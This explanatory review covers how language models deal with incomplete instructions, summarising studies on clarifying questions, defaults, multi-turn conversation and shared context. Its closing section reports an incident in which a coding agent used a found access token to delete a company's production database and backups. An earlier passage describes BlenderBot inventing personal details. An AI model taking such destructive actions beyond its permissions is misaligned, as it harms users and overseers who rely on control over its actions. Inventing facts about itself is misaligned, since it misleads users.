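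Gemini asked about nearly every gap and still got about six structures wrong per session. Some of the answers it received may have been wrong, as happened in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026). In that version of the game, another language model answered the builder's questions and saw only the coordinates of the finished structure. When the builder asked how many blocks "the stack" should have, the answer was wrong 23% of the time, because the answering model couldn't tell which stack the builder meant. Bila and colleagues describe the answers in their experiment as consistently correct. If some were wrong, their accuracy figures understate how well the models would have built with reliable answers.

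The best strategy also depends on how often the builder errs after asking. If the builder succeeds with probability *a* after hearing the answer, asking is worth 20*a* − 15, and guessing is better when *p* exceeds *a* − 0.25. Gemini's results imply that *a* was below 0.8, which makes asking worth less than one point. If Gemini had guessed with Pia and succeeded as often as it did in the rating version, it would have earned nearly eight points. Asking Pia was therefore an even worse choice than the simple threshold indicates.

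Whitten and colleagues also show that a good score is weak evidence that a builder understands the speaker. They wrote software that decides when to ask a question. One of its rules is to ask whenever a number is missing and no question has been used, regardless of who is speaking. With this software and several other aids, GPT-4o-mini built 94.6% of structures correctly, compared with 76.7% without the questions.

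### How people compare

In the human version, people did adjust their questions to the speaker, but only 40 participants, half of the sample, asked any. These 40 asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, an average of about 7.4 questions to Lisa and 5.5 to Pia each.

Their game differed in that nobody answered their questions, so asking couldn't help them build the structure. Asking also didn't lose them any points and took only the effort of typing. The half of the sample who asked questions may have been expressing uncertainty rather than trying to maximise a score, and the other half asked none. Across the whole sample, the averages fall to about 3.7 questions to Lisa and 2.8 to Pia.

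The human figures therefore show that people were sensitive to the speaker, but not that they would have found the best strategy under the models' payoffs. Among people who asked questions, the difference was about two questions per person. Ideal play in the models' game would produce a difference of twelve, and Claude's difference was one. Measuring the gap between people and models would require a human study with the same answers and payoffs.

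In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) reports that participants in a block-building game and a picture game adapted quickly as a group, but some individuals didn't adapt at all. Mayn also found that people, like models, can judge one way and act another. Participants rated ChatGPT as very good at communicating cooperatively, yet they were more likely to take a message literally if they thought it came from ChatGPT than if they thought it came from an adult.

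### No picture of the speaker, or one that isn't used?

The models in Build What I Mean may have failed to form an accurate picture of Pia and Lisa, or they may have formed one but not used it when asking questions. The evidence suggests that the explanation differs between models.

GPT-5.1 is the clearest case of a model that tracked which speaker was reliable but didn't act on it. Its confidence fell with Lisa and recovered with Pia, which requires some record of who had been reliable, but it almost never asked either of them anything. Claude's confidence hardly changed, so there is little evidence that it tracked reliability. Gemini falls between the two. In the rating version, it was less confident with Lisa and copied the last blocks less often for her than for Pia. In the question version, it asked about the gaps in the instructions, but it asked both speakers almost equally often.

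When the models did form impressions of the users, these were partly wrong. At the end of a session, the models said Pia's instructions were easier to follow because Lisa left out more information. In fact, both left out the same amount, and the difference was whether the missing information could be filled in from context. The models' explanation gives no particular reason to treat Pia's omissions as safe to fill in, which may be why Gemini kept questioning her.

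The comparison between the two versions of the game is also weakened because models rated their confidence and asked questions in separate sessions. Being asked for a rating after every structure could prompt a model to consider how reliable the speaker is, something it might never do otherwise. Collecting ratings and questions in the same session would show whether GPT-5.1 asks nothing even right after reporting that it is unsure.

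*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) ran into the same difficulty with factual questions. The study gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from a dataset that marks which ones are ambiguous. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge ambiguity, but when told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of them. Several models also flagged more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous, so some of this apparent recognition may just be a readiness to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

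Reasoning before acting may help a model use information it already has. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a small maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its internal activity could detect with complete accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers then estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given the information in that activity. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first.

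The probes became less accurate after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a more accurate internal record of the maze. However, Okcu and colleagues had to infer which positions the model valued from its moves. Before reasoning, those inferred values predicted its next move only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In three failures that are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

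Tests of newer agents on underspecified tasks mostly record what the agents do, which leaves open whether they recognise intent and fail to act on it. Wen and colleagues classed most runs as unaware of a gap in the instructions, including those of GPT-5.4, but they used this label whenever neither the visible reasoning nor the answer mentioned a gap, so it would also cover an agent that noticed one and said nothing. They also found that runs with a stated assumption often lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness. One explanation they offer is that agents mention a gap mainly when it is serious, which would mean that recognition depends on how much is missing.

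In the AM-Bench experiments, Huang and colleagues paired five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, with four harnesses. How often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so a low rate of questions doesn't show a fixed limit on what a model understands. The results don't prove that the models recognised the same gaps every time, because a harness can change what a model sees as well as how it acts.

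## Why do trained models fall back on defaults?

Researchers attribute defaults to the text models learn from, the way people rate replies, models' reliance on their own earlier guesses, and benchmarks and prompts that reward finishing without a pause. Experiments have directly tested the effects of ratings and early guesses, and each explains part of the behaviour. The claims about training text and benchmarks rest mostly on argument.

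### Learning from many writers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text by a vast number of writers. For each actual next word *w*, training applies a penalty of −log P(*w*), where P(*w*) is the probability the model gave that word. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70% of writers who use a certain sentence about "football" mean soccer, a model that sees only that sentence should give soccer a probability of 70%.

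Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this is why models misread individual users. They write *C* for the conversation so far, *I* for the user's intent and *R* for the reply:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) · P(*I* | *C*), summed over the possible intents

One explanation distinguishes a model's ability to work out the user's intent from its ability to do the task once the intent is clear. On this account, when the conversation contains little about the user, the model assumes the intent of an "average user". The evidence offered for this is that large and small models lose a similar share of their performance when users reveal their requirements gradually.

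That pattern has other possible explanations, such as similar tuning or some feature of the test. By the end of the test, the simulated user has also supplied every detail, so missing information can explain a wrong early guess but not a wrong final answer. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths problems by training small open models, although Liu and colleagues claim that better training alone can't close it.

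Pretraining also doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer every time. A model that had learned the 70% figure would still write about American football in 30% of its replies. In Mo and colleagues' experiment, later training removed the variation from Qwen3-8B's translations of the phrase about the cat and its owner, leaving the reading that the base version had chosen less often.

### Ratings that stop at the first reply

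After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and then on preferences. In preference tuning, people or another model compare replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. If raters see only the next reply, they can't see the better answer that a clarifying question would have led to.

Suppose 100 people ask a question about football, and 60 mean soccer. Answering about soccer right away satisfies those 60. Asking which sport they mean might satisfy 95, but only after the next reply. Raters who judge only the first reply will tend to prefer the immediate answer, while those who judge the whole exchange will prefer the clarifying question.

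In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out which stage of training matters. They studied three ways people establish common ground: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took human conversations about emotional support, teaching and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message from the same history. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain these acts.

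The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, an open model, and tested it at ten points during each stage. Training on example conversations had no clear effect on how well the model agreed with people about when to use these acts. During preference tuning, agreement fell steadily as training went on (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts). One possible reason is that questions were less common in the preferred replies (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%).

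This is good evidence that preference tuning can harm a model's timing, but weaker evidence that it stops models from asking. After preference tuning, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of Mistral's messages. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference within the margin of error, while people used them in 3.1% of messages. Mistral was already asking very few clarifying questions before preference tuning, either because it had mostly stopped or because it had never started.

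In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to recommend films, gifts and plants. Each request was based on up to four preferences, some of which were left out. GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when the request revealed one preference or none. In the film task, where a simulated user could answer questions, conversations that began with a question produced no recommendation at first, but the films recommended later fitted the user's preferences much better.

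Herlihy and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 learned this habit from ratings of single replies, and that raters might also want different things than users do. They called this a conjecture, and their experiment measured the habit but did not test its cause.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, compared two ways of ranking the same clarifying questions. A small model wrote six for each factual question. One method ranked them with a reward model, a program trained to imitate ratings of single replies. The other simulated each user's response, let the model answer, and ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they expected. The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

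| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus ratings of the single reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus ratings of the final outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of the outcome clearly taught the models to ask more useful questions. But the method also had access to the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so looking one turn ahead may account for only part of the advantage. Every model in this comparison asked a question every time, so we can't tell from it whether ratings of single replies make models ask less often.

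In a further version that could choose between asking and answering, Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time before outcome-based training and about 56% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching version on ratings of single replies, so the claim that such ratings suppress questions remains plausible but untested.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) built on this work with a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. It includes 432 that call for no grounding, so it can also detect models that ask too many questions. Direct answers are less dominant in some newer tests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that when users revealed a question piece by piece to models with document search, 44.2% of replies attempted an answer and 40.7% asked for clarification.

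### Early guesses that persist

A wrong guess would matter less if models dropped it when the missing details arrived. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests whether they do. In one of its maths problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next messages mention his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60. A model that answers at this point will probably say three hours. The last message mentions the melting, and the model should then revise its answer to five hours.

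The researchers split 90 to 120 instructions in this way for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one detail per message. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and repeated each conversation ten times.

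Models scored 39% lower on average when the details were spread over several messages than when they received the original instruction all at once. To check whether rewording the instruction had caused the drop, the researchers also put all the separate details into one message. The models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the drop came from spreading out the details. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

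The paper divides the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. For the ten scores on one instruction, it defines

Aptitude = 90th percentile

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, a good run and a bad run on the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but small differences early in a conversation seem to have determined whether they did. Minimizing randomness in the models' word choice still left a gap of about 30 points.

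The researchers examined the conversations and found that models answered too early, filled gaps with wrong assumptions and then relied too heavily on those answers. This doesn't prove that the early answers caused the later failures, because a hard problem could cause both.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a model's early guesses by removing them. They took completed conversations from the same benchmark, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. If early guesses were the main problem, this should have recovered most of the lost performance.

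Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovered roughly 15% of the about 18.6 points the five models had lost when they received the details gradually. The average gain was small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to software tools but fell by 13.3 for code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program contains work worth keeping.

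Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these gains were luck, since running a model again can change its answer. In a smaller check on Qwen3-14B that allowed for this, 57 of 219 replacements improved the result, 35 made it worse and the rest made no difference.

Earlier replies therefore cause some later failures, but they don't account for most of the average drop. The method removes everything the model wrote, so it can't show how much of the harm came from guesses in particular. It also removes any question that the user's next message was answering, which could make that message harder to understand.

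Newer models still lose performance in split conversations, but less than older ones. Philippe Laban, who co-led the original study, and his team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o.

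Other benchmarks show similar failures. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tracked the changes more reliably. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that frontier models sometimes keep relying on details that no longer apply.

The size of the drop in ordinary use is uncertain. The benchmark could overstate it because the simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and just adds the next detail, whereas a real user might point out the mistake. It could also understate the drop, since the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs and the benchmark counts the best answer in the conversation even if a worse one follows. Spreading a task over several messages can sometimes help. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, GPT-4o did better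 over several turns than with all the requests in one prompt, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse.

### Benchmarks and system prompts that favour finishing

Most benchmarks give the model a complete instruction and score a single reply. If an instruction accidentally leaves something out, a clarifying question usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so always guessing maximizes the expected score. Even *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* counts the best of several answers, so an extra guess doesn't directly lower the score.

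Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to pick the ones that guess. How much this has shaped current models is unknown. Researchers could measure the effect by selecting some versions of a model with benchmarks that give credit for clarifying questions and others with benchmarks that don't, then comparing how the selected versions handle gaps in instructions.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, are easier to test because they take effect immediately. Herlihy and colleagues tried two on GPT-4. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information changed little, but when it was told to ask about important factors that the user hadn't specified, it asked far more often and its recommendations for vague requests improved.

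A model that asks more questions may still ask them at the wrong times, though. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate of 27.9%, but its agreement with people about when to ask them improved only modestly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, warning the models that details might arrive gradually raised performance by just 1%.

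These experiments all encouraged models to notice gaps or ask about them. None tested a prompt that tells a model to finish without interrupting the user. Such a prompt may well make models rely more on defaults, but they also fall back on defaults without one. The models that got lost in split conversations had received only basic material for the task, such as a list of tools.

### When a default is reasonable

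Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is rational for a model whose training rewards helpfulness. A provisional answer gives the user something to work with, and many people would rather correct a draft itinerary than answer five questions first. Herlihy and colleagues also accept that, for some users, a better recommendation may not be worth the effort of answering questions. If nearly everyone who sends a request wants the same thing, a default gives it to them immediately.

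A default works less well for people whose needs differ from the majority's, especially if they can't tell that the system made a choice. Suppose 100 travellers ask a chatbot to plan a week in China. Ninety hold passports that let them enter without a visa, and ten need one. The chatbot assumes that nobody needs a visa and doesn't mention the subject. The ninety get a useful itinerary without having to answer a question about visas, but the ten aren't told that they need one.

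The other ten get the same itinerary. If the hotels are too expensive, they can see the prices and ask for cheaper ones. But the reply doesn't mention that the itinerary depends on their passport, and someone who has never needed a visa may not think to check. If the company asks for a rating straight away, all 100 may give the reply full marks, and the ten will discover the visa problem at the airport. Training on those ratings would strengthen the default, even though it didn't work for those ten.

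Even if the ten noticed the omission and marked the reply down, their ratings might have no effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers often merge several raters' judgements into a single majority label, which can teach a system to serve only the majority. With 90 votes against 10, the label would favour the itinerary without the visa warning.

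## Which human inferences fail without shared surroundings and history?

Lena is cooking when her two-year-old walks into the kitchen. She looks at the bread knife on the edge of the counter and says to her husband, Tom, "Put that somewhere safe." He puts it on the top shelf, though she didn't mention a knife, a child or a shelf. If she had said the same thing while holding out a passport a week before a trip, the danger would have been losing it, and Tom would have put it in the desk drawer.

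Neither a system nor a person could work out what Lena wants from the sentence alone. Experiments suggest that many failures of this kind happen because the system lacked a fact that someone could have given it. Others happen even when it has all the facts. There is little evidence so far that a system needs a body to make these inferences, but researchers have mostly tested systems without one, so they can't rule it out.

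### Six kinds of context

In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey of how language depends on its setting, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) write that common ground includes social norms, the goals of a joint task, common knowledge and earlier talk. They add two kinds of context from the physical situation: what people can see and what they are doing with their bodies. Tom uses all six. The table shows what three kinds of AI system would have instead if Lena typed her request to them. The agent in the last column can save notes between conversations.

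| Context | What Tom has | Text-only model | Model with images | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Lena wants him to act now, not to offer advice | General norms from training | The same | The same, plus any standing rules |
| Joint goals | They are keeping the child away from danger | Only goals that Lena states | Clues in the photo | Goals saved from earlier tasks |
| Common knowledge | Knives cut and toddlers grab things | Much of it, from training | The same | The same, plus saved facts about the family |
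| Earlier talk | Yesterday the child opened the low drawer | The current conversation | The current conversation and its photos | Notes on past conversations, if it finds them |
| What both can see | Lena is looking at the knife | Only what she describes | One view of the room | Whatever its tools or camera show |
| What both are doing | He can reach the shelf, and she can correct him on the way | Nothing | A single moment | A record of its own actions |

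Different words in the request depend on different kinds of context. "That" depends mostly on where Lena is looking, and "safe" depends on the child coming in. Yesterday's talk about the drawer helps Tom choose the place. Common knowledge is the easiest of the six kinds for a text-only model to acquire, since people have written a lot about toddlers and knives.

A photo shows the model only part of what Tom can see. If Lena's photo includes both the knife and a bottle of bleach, the model may give sensible advice about the bleach while she assumes it means the knife. Fried and colleagues describe this risk in tasks where partners see different parts of a scene. The partners can reach a false agreement, each wrongly believing they have settled on the same thing.

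A shared history also lets people say less. In PhotoBook, a game in which pairs repeatedly discuss photographs, players shorten a phrase like "the strange bike with three wheels" to "strange bike". Lena and Tom may have moved so many things out of the child's reach that "somewhere safe" now means the top shelf. A visitor wouldn't know this from looking around the kitchen.

### Can a longer memory restore shared context?

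Suppose Lena has an agent scan her passport and then types, "Put that somewhere safe." The agent can tell that she means the scan, because they have just been discussing it. But "safe" could mean private, which suggests an encrypted folder on her laptop, or safe from loss, which suggests a copy online. A friend who remembered that she lost all her files when her last laptop broke would probably infer that she meant safe from loss.

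The philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) argue in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* that the design of current language models may prevent them from handling context as people do. They propose eleven criteria for a good conversational partner. For example, such a partner should interpret words such as "here" and "tall" in context, keep track of what both sides have accepted, and take a correction without making the user repeat everything. It should also remember earlier conversations, keep separate ones apart, and let users check how it understands the situation.

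Their argument starts from the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest text drops out. The model may then lose track of what "that" refers to, drift off topic or contradict its own earlier advice. Developers can try to prevent this in several ways, each with a drawback:

- The system can summarise the conversation so far, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later.
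- A larger window holds more text, but it costs more to run, and the model still has to pick out what is relevant.
- An external memory can store facts outside the window, but the system has to retrieve the right ones at the right time.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick also see a tension between keeping a conversation coherent and avoiding context collapse, in which audiences with different expectations merge into one. The idea of context collapse comes from research on broadcasting and social media. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television carried the same speeches to both. An agent that serves Lena at home and at work could similarly mix up the two settings. If it has learned that she likes to keep important documents in the family's shared folder, it might put a client's contract there too.

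These difficulties don't show that shared context is impossible. The passport request comes one message after the scan, so both fit in any context window. The agent may still choose the wrong folder because nobody told it about the broken laptop. People also forget things and remember only the gist, yet they understand each other most of the time.

Gvoždiak (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Pragmatics beyond humans*. Engineers use "context" for the text in the window and the training data, while linguists use it for the situation of speaking and what the speakers take for granted. Gvoždiak argues that adding more text or training data doesn't supply that situation or those shared assumptions. When two people take different things for granted, talking usually brings their assumptions closer together. He thinks a person and a model can't converge this way, because the assumptions available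 to each are too different to compare.

Gvoždiak also draws on the philosopher John Searle, who held that no finite list could state all the background assumptions behind a sentence. If so, no context window could hold them all. A single model serves many audiences and plays many roles, which adds to context collapse. Gvoždiak calls the combined result "context frustration", in which users keep supplying context but the system's understanding repeatedly fails to match their own.

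Searle's point applies to people too, though. Lena and Tom couldn't list everything they take for granted. A new babysitter would share far less of it but could still see the child and move the knife, because a listener needs only the few background facts that affect the request. The claim that people and models can't converge is also hard to reconcile with the block-building game Build What I Mean, where models with only text usually filled in a cooperative speaker's omissions correctly.

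The argument is more convincing if it is about which facts reach the system. Tom noticed the child without anyone telling him that the child mattered. A user who types a request has to guess what the system doesn't know, and a larger context window won't help if the user leaves out the crucial fact.

### Missing details and saved preferences

When a system fails, the first thing to check is whether a stranger with exactly the same input would have succeeded. If not, the input lacked something that even a person would need. If the stranger would have succeeded, the next check is whether the system succeeds once someone states the relevant fact in words. If it does, it can manage without a body. Only the failures that remain could be due to the lack of a body, and most of those will have other explanations, such as weak reasoning.

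The first question matters most for SynthDCB, a benchmark in which agents control simulated devices in homes, cars and phones. In *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 314 tasks, each worded in eight styles. "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%" became "Turn that bedroom light down to 20%, will ya?" in the colloquial style and "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer" in the implicit one. The table shows the share of tasks that the four strongest models completed.

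| Model | Standard wording | Colloquial, same details | Details left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.2% | 71.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 61.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.7% | 71.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.0% | 59.9% | 31.2% |

Leaving details implicit cut GPT-6 Astra's success by 36.3 points, far more than colloquial wording did. But, as with the digits task from Orchid, the benchmark scored the agents against the original targets, and nobody could infer exactly 20% from "a little dimmer".

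A stranger would therefore have failed many of these tasks as well. A task also counts as failed if any part of it is wrong. Astra's accuracy on individual device settings fell less, from about 98% to 75%, so it often did part of what the user wanted. The 36.3-point drop is better evidence of how much the omitted details mattered than of how poorly Astra understands people.

The benchmark also tests whether saved notes can replace a shared history. In its main set of 2,560 tasks, 114 settings depended on a preference in the agent's memory, which could also contain similar but irrelevant notes. Astra looked up the right record and reached the right setting 99.4% of the time. When it had to save or update a preference, it succeeded only 62.5% of the time, though some of those failures may reflect strict rules about the order of steps.

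This is encouraging for the case of Lena's passport, since an agent with a note about the broken laptop could probably use it. However, the benchmark may make it fairly clear when a preference matters. One task explicitly mentions "Alex's preferred temperature" for a room, but "Put that somewhere safe" gives no hint that an old laptop is relevant. The agent would also have had to save the note when the laptop broke, long before anyone knew it would matter.

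### What a photo can replace

People on internet forums often post a photo with a short question and rely on strangers to work out the rest. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 86,052 such posts from nine Korean sites and filtered them down to 653. They dropped questions that older models could answer well and those that didn't depend on the photo. In one post, a user shows a piece of metal left on the ceiling after taking down a hook and asks, "How do I remove this?"

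GPT-5.1 then rewrote each question to state what the user had left out, and human annotators corrected the rewrites. The photo stayed the same. Another model scored the answers against a checklist and gave partial credit.

| Model | Original question | Rewritten question | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2 | 53.0 | 7.8 |
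| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 | 21.7 |

The forum posts show that someone could identify the object without having seen the asker's ceiling in person. The people who answered had only the same photo and words as the models. They did have an advantage as a group, since thousands of people may read a post and only someone who recognises the object needs to reply.

Clarifying the user's intent accounts for only part of the gain from rewriting, because the rewriter also described the photo and looked up names. When a player asked whether there were more dragons "besides those 3 baby dragons", the rewritten question named the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest, so the model no longer had to recognise the game itself.

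Much of the benefit of rewriting users' questions seems to come from facts that a web search can find. Rewriting added 9.6 points to GPT-5's score without search, but only 4.1 with it. Choi and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for what users leave unsaid, because GPT-5 scored 55.6 on the original questions with search and 57.6 on the rewritten ones without it. But that difference is only two points, and the rewriter had already used web search.

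Common knowledge also varies between places. Models mistook orange bags beside a rural Korean road for safety markers or wasp traps, while Korean drivers would know that the bags hold sand for winter roads. A judge model attributed 12.7% of errors to missing cultural knowledge before rewriting and 19.0% afterwards. Rewriting can't have reduced the models' knowledge of Korea, so the rise probably reflects errors that the judge had first attributed to other causes.

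Rewriting helped less in a pilot with 100 English questions, adding 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5-Nano gained 21.7 points in Korean but only 3.2 in English, so the size of the benefit depends on how well a model already knows the user's language and culture. A single sentence could give a model the same knowledge about the sandbags that drivers get from living in Korea.

### When the conversation contains every fact

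Some failures have nothing to do with missing surroundings. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) gave five models short conversations that mentioned a few things, such as a helicopter and a drum, and then asked, "Why can it fly?" Only the helicopter can fly, so "it" is clear from common sense. In a harder version, the conversation also mentioned an owl, so "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl.

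When only one thing fitted, every model was right more than 90% of the time in all five languages tested. A reply counted as right if it covered the helicopter, even if it also discussed the drum. On average, 59% to 80% of replies, depending on the model, mentioned only the right thing. The other replies didn't necessarily show confusion, since a reply might mention in passing that drums can't fly.

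When the user's words could refer to either of two things, a model passed if it asked which one the user meant, hedged, or explained both. Most failing replies discussed one and ignored the other. GPT-4o passed in 81% of the English conversations, but GPT-4o-mini stayed below 13% in every language. Qwen3-32B had the best average across languages, at 70%. When the user also asked for simple language, the best average was 38%, from DeepSeek v3.

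The conversations were the same length in both conditions and contained the same facts, so the drop can't be due to lost context. The request for simple language seems to have made the models less likely to mention a second possibility. Someone who asks for simple language may be a child or a learner, and may be less likely to notice that the answer is about the wrong thing.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer replies that dealt with both possibilities, using only conversations about flying. Its success on questions about other properties, such as swimming or being sweet, rose from 13% to 96%. The training gave the model no new access to the world, so it had previously lacked the habit of dealing with both possibilities. However, 60% of its replies were now clarifying questions, which always counted as correct. The comparison included only questions with two possible answers,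 so it can't show whether the model had also started to ask when the answer was obvious.

So even if Lena's request fully described the kitchen, including both the knife and the bleach, a model could still pick one and leave the other within the child's reach.

### What a body might add

Tom's body helps him in the kitchen partly by giving him information. He can turn to see what Lena is looking at and notice the child without being asked. If he reaches for the low drawer, Lena can say "higher" before he opens it. Someone on the phone has a body but none of these advantages, and would have to ask what "that" was.

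A camera could supply some of the same information if it covered the right part of the room and the system could pick out the relevant details. Lena could also correct a robot partway through a task if it moved slowly enough and could still take spoken instructions. On this view, a body is one way to get the facts, and other ways may also work.

Some physical knowledge may be harder to replace. Tom can feel that the shelf wobbles, or that the knife will slide off if he leaves it there. He might struggle to put this into words, and a camera might miss it. None of the experiments on devices, photos or flying things required that kind of knowledge, so they don't show whether systems that lack a body can do without it.

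### What people assume a chatbot knows

Whether a system gets the facts it needs also depends on what people think it already knows. Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025), in *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, asked 32 Hungarian university students to chat in English with BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta. Each student talked to it about any topic they chose on three consecutive days, for a total of 96 conversations. The researchers looked for signs of what the students took for granted.

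Many students treated BlenderBot as someone they had met before. On the second and third days, 17 of the 64 conversations opened with a reference to an earlier day, such as "Hi again, how's nursing school?" Students also expected the bot to understand idioms, irony and popular culture. One asked, "Cat got your tongue?" and the bot replied that it was angry with its cat. Another student said they disliked a famous hiking trail. When the bot objected that the trail was one of the longest in the country, the student answered, "Exactly for that reason." The bot kept talking about the trail, and the student left.

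Others tested the bot before relying on it. One student's first message was "Do you know what a whale is?" The next day, the student asked for a pancake recipe, and on the third day offered to teach the bot a word.

The students changed how they talked as they learned what worked. The average conversation grew from 344 words on the first day to 439 on the second and third. A student whose ironic remarks kept failing eventually wrote, "Can we switch subjects?" and the bot did. Conversations went most smoothly when students said explicitly what they meant. When BlenderBot expressed sympathy about cancelled classes, one student explained, "Don't be sorry, it's great, finally I can rest."

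Dombi and colleagues interpret this as a shift from habits that work with other people to messages designed for the bot. The evidence is suggestive but limited. They didn't interview the students or compare the conversations with human ones, so a remark like "May the force be with you" could be a test, a joke or a genuine assumption. Longer conversations may mean the students felt more at ease. The researchers also link abrupt endings to frustration, but 25 of the 32 students left without a goodbye on the first day, and typing a command was the only way to end the chat.

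Current chatbots handle idioms far better than BlenderBot did, so users may now have less reason to spell things out. This could make missing facts harder to spot, because a chatbot that handles irony may still have no information about the user's kitchen. BlenderBot made them even harder to spot by inventing personal details. It told students that it had just walked its dog, and it told one student that it lived in an apartment and later that it lived in a house. A student who believed any of this would have had little reason to explain things that a dog owner with a home would probably know.

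## What goes wrong when agents act on incomplete instructions?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The database held the live data that the company and its customers relied on. The next day, founder Jer Crane (lifeof_jer on X) wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. In nine seconds, it deleted the database and the backups stored with it, using a single command to Railway, the hosting provider.

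According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, an AI agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which the company hadn't realised allowed deletions. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge warned that some details came from the agent's own explanation, which may be unreliable.

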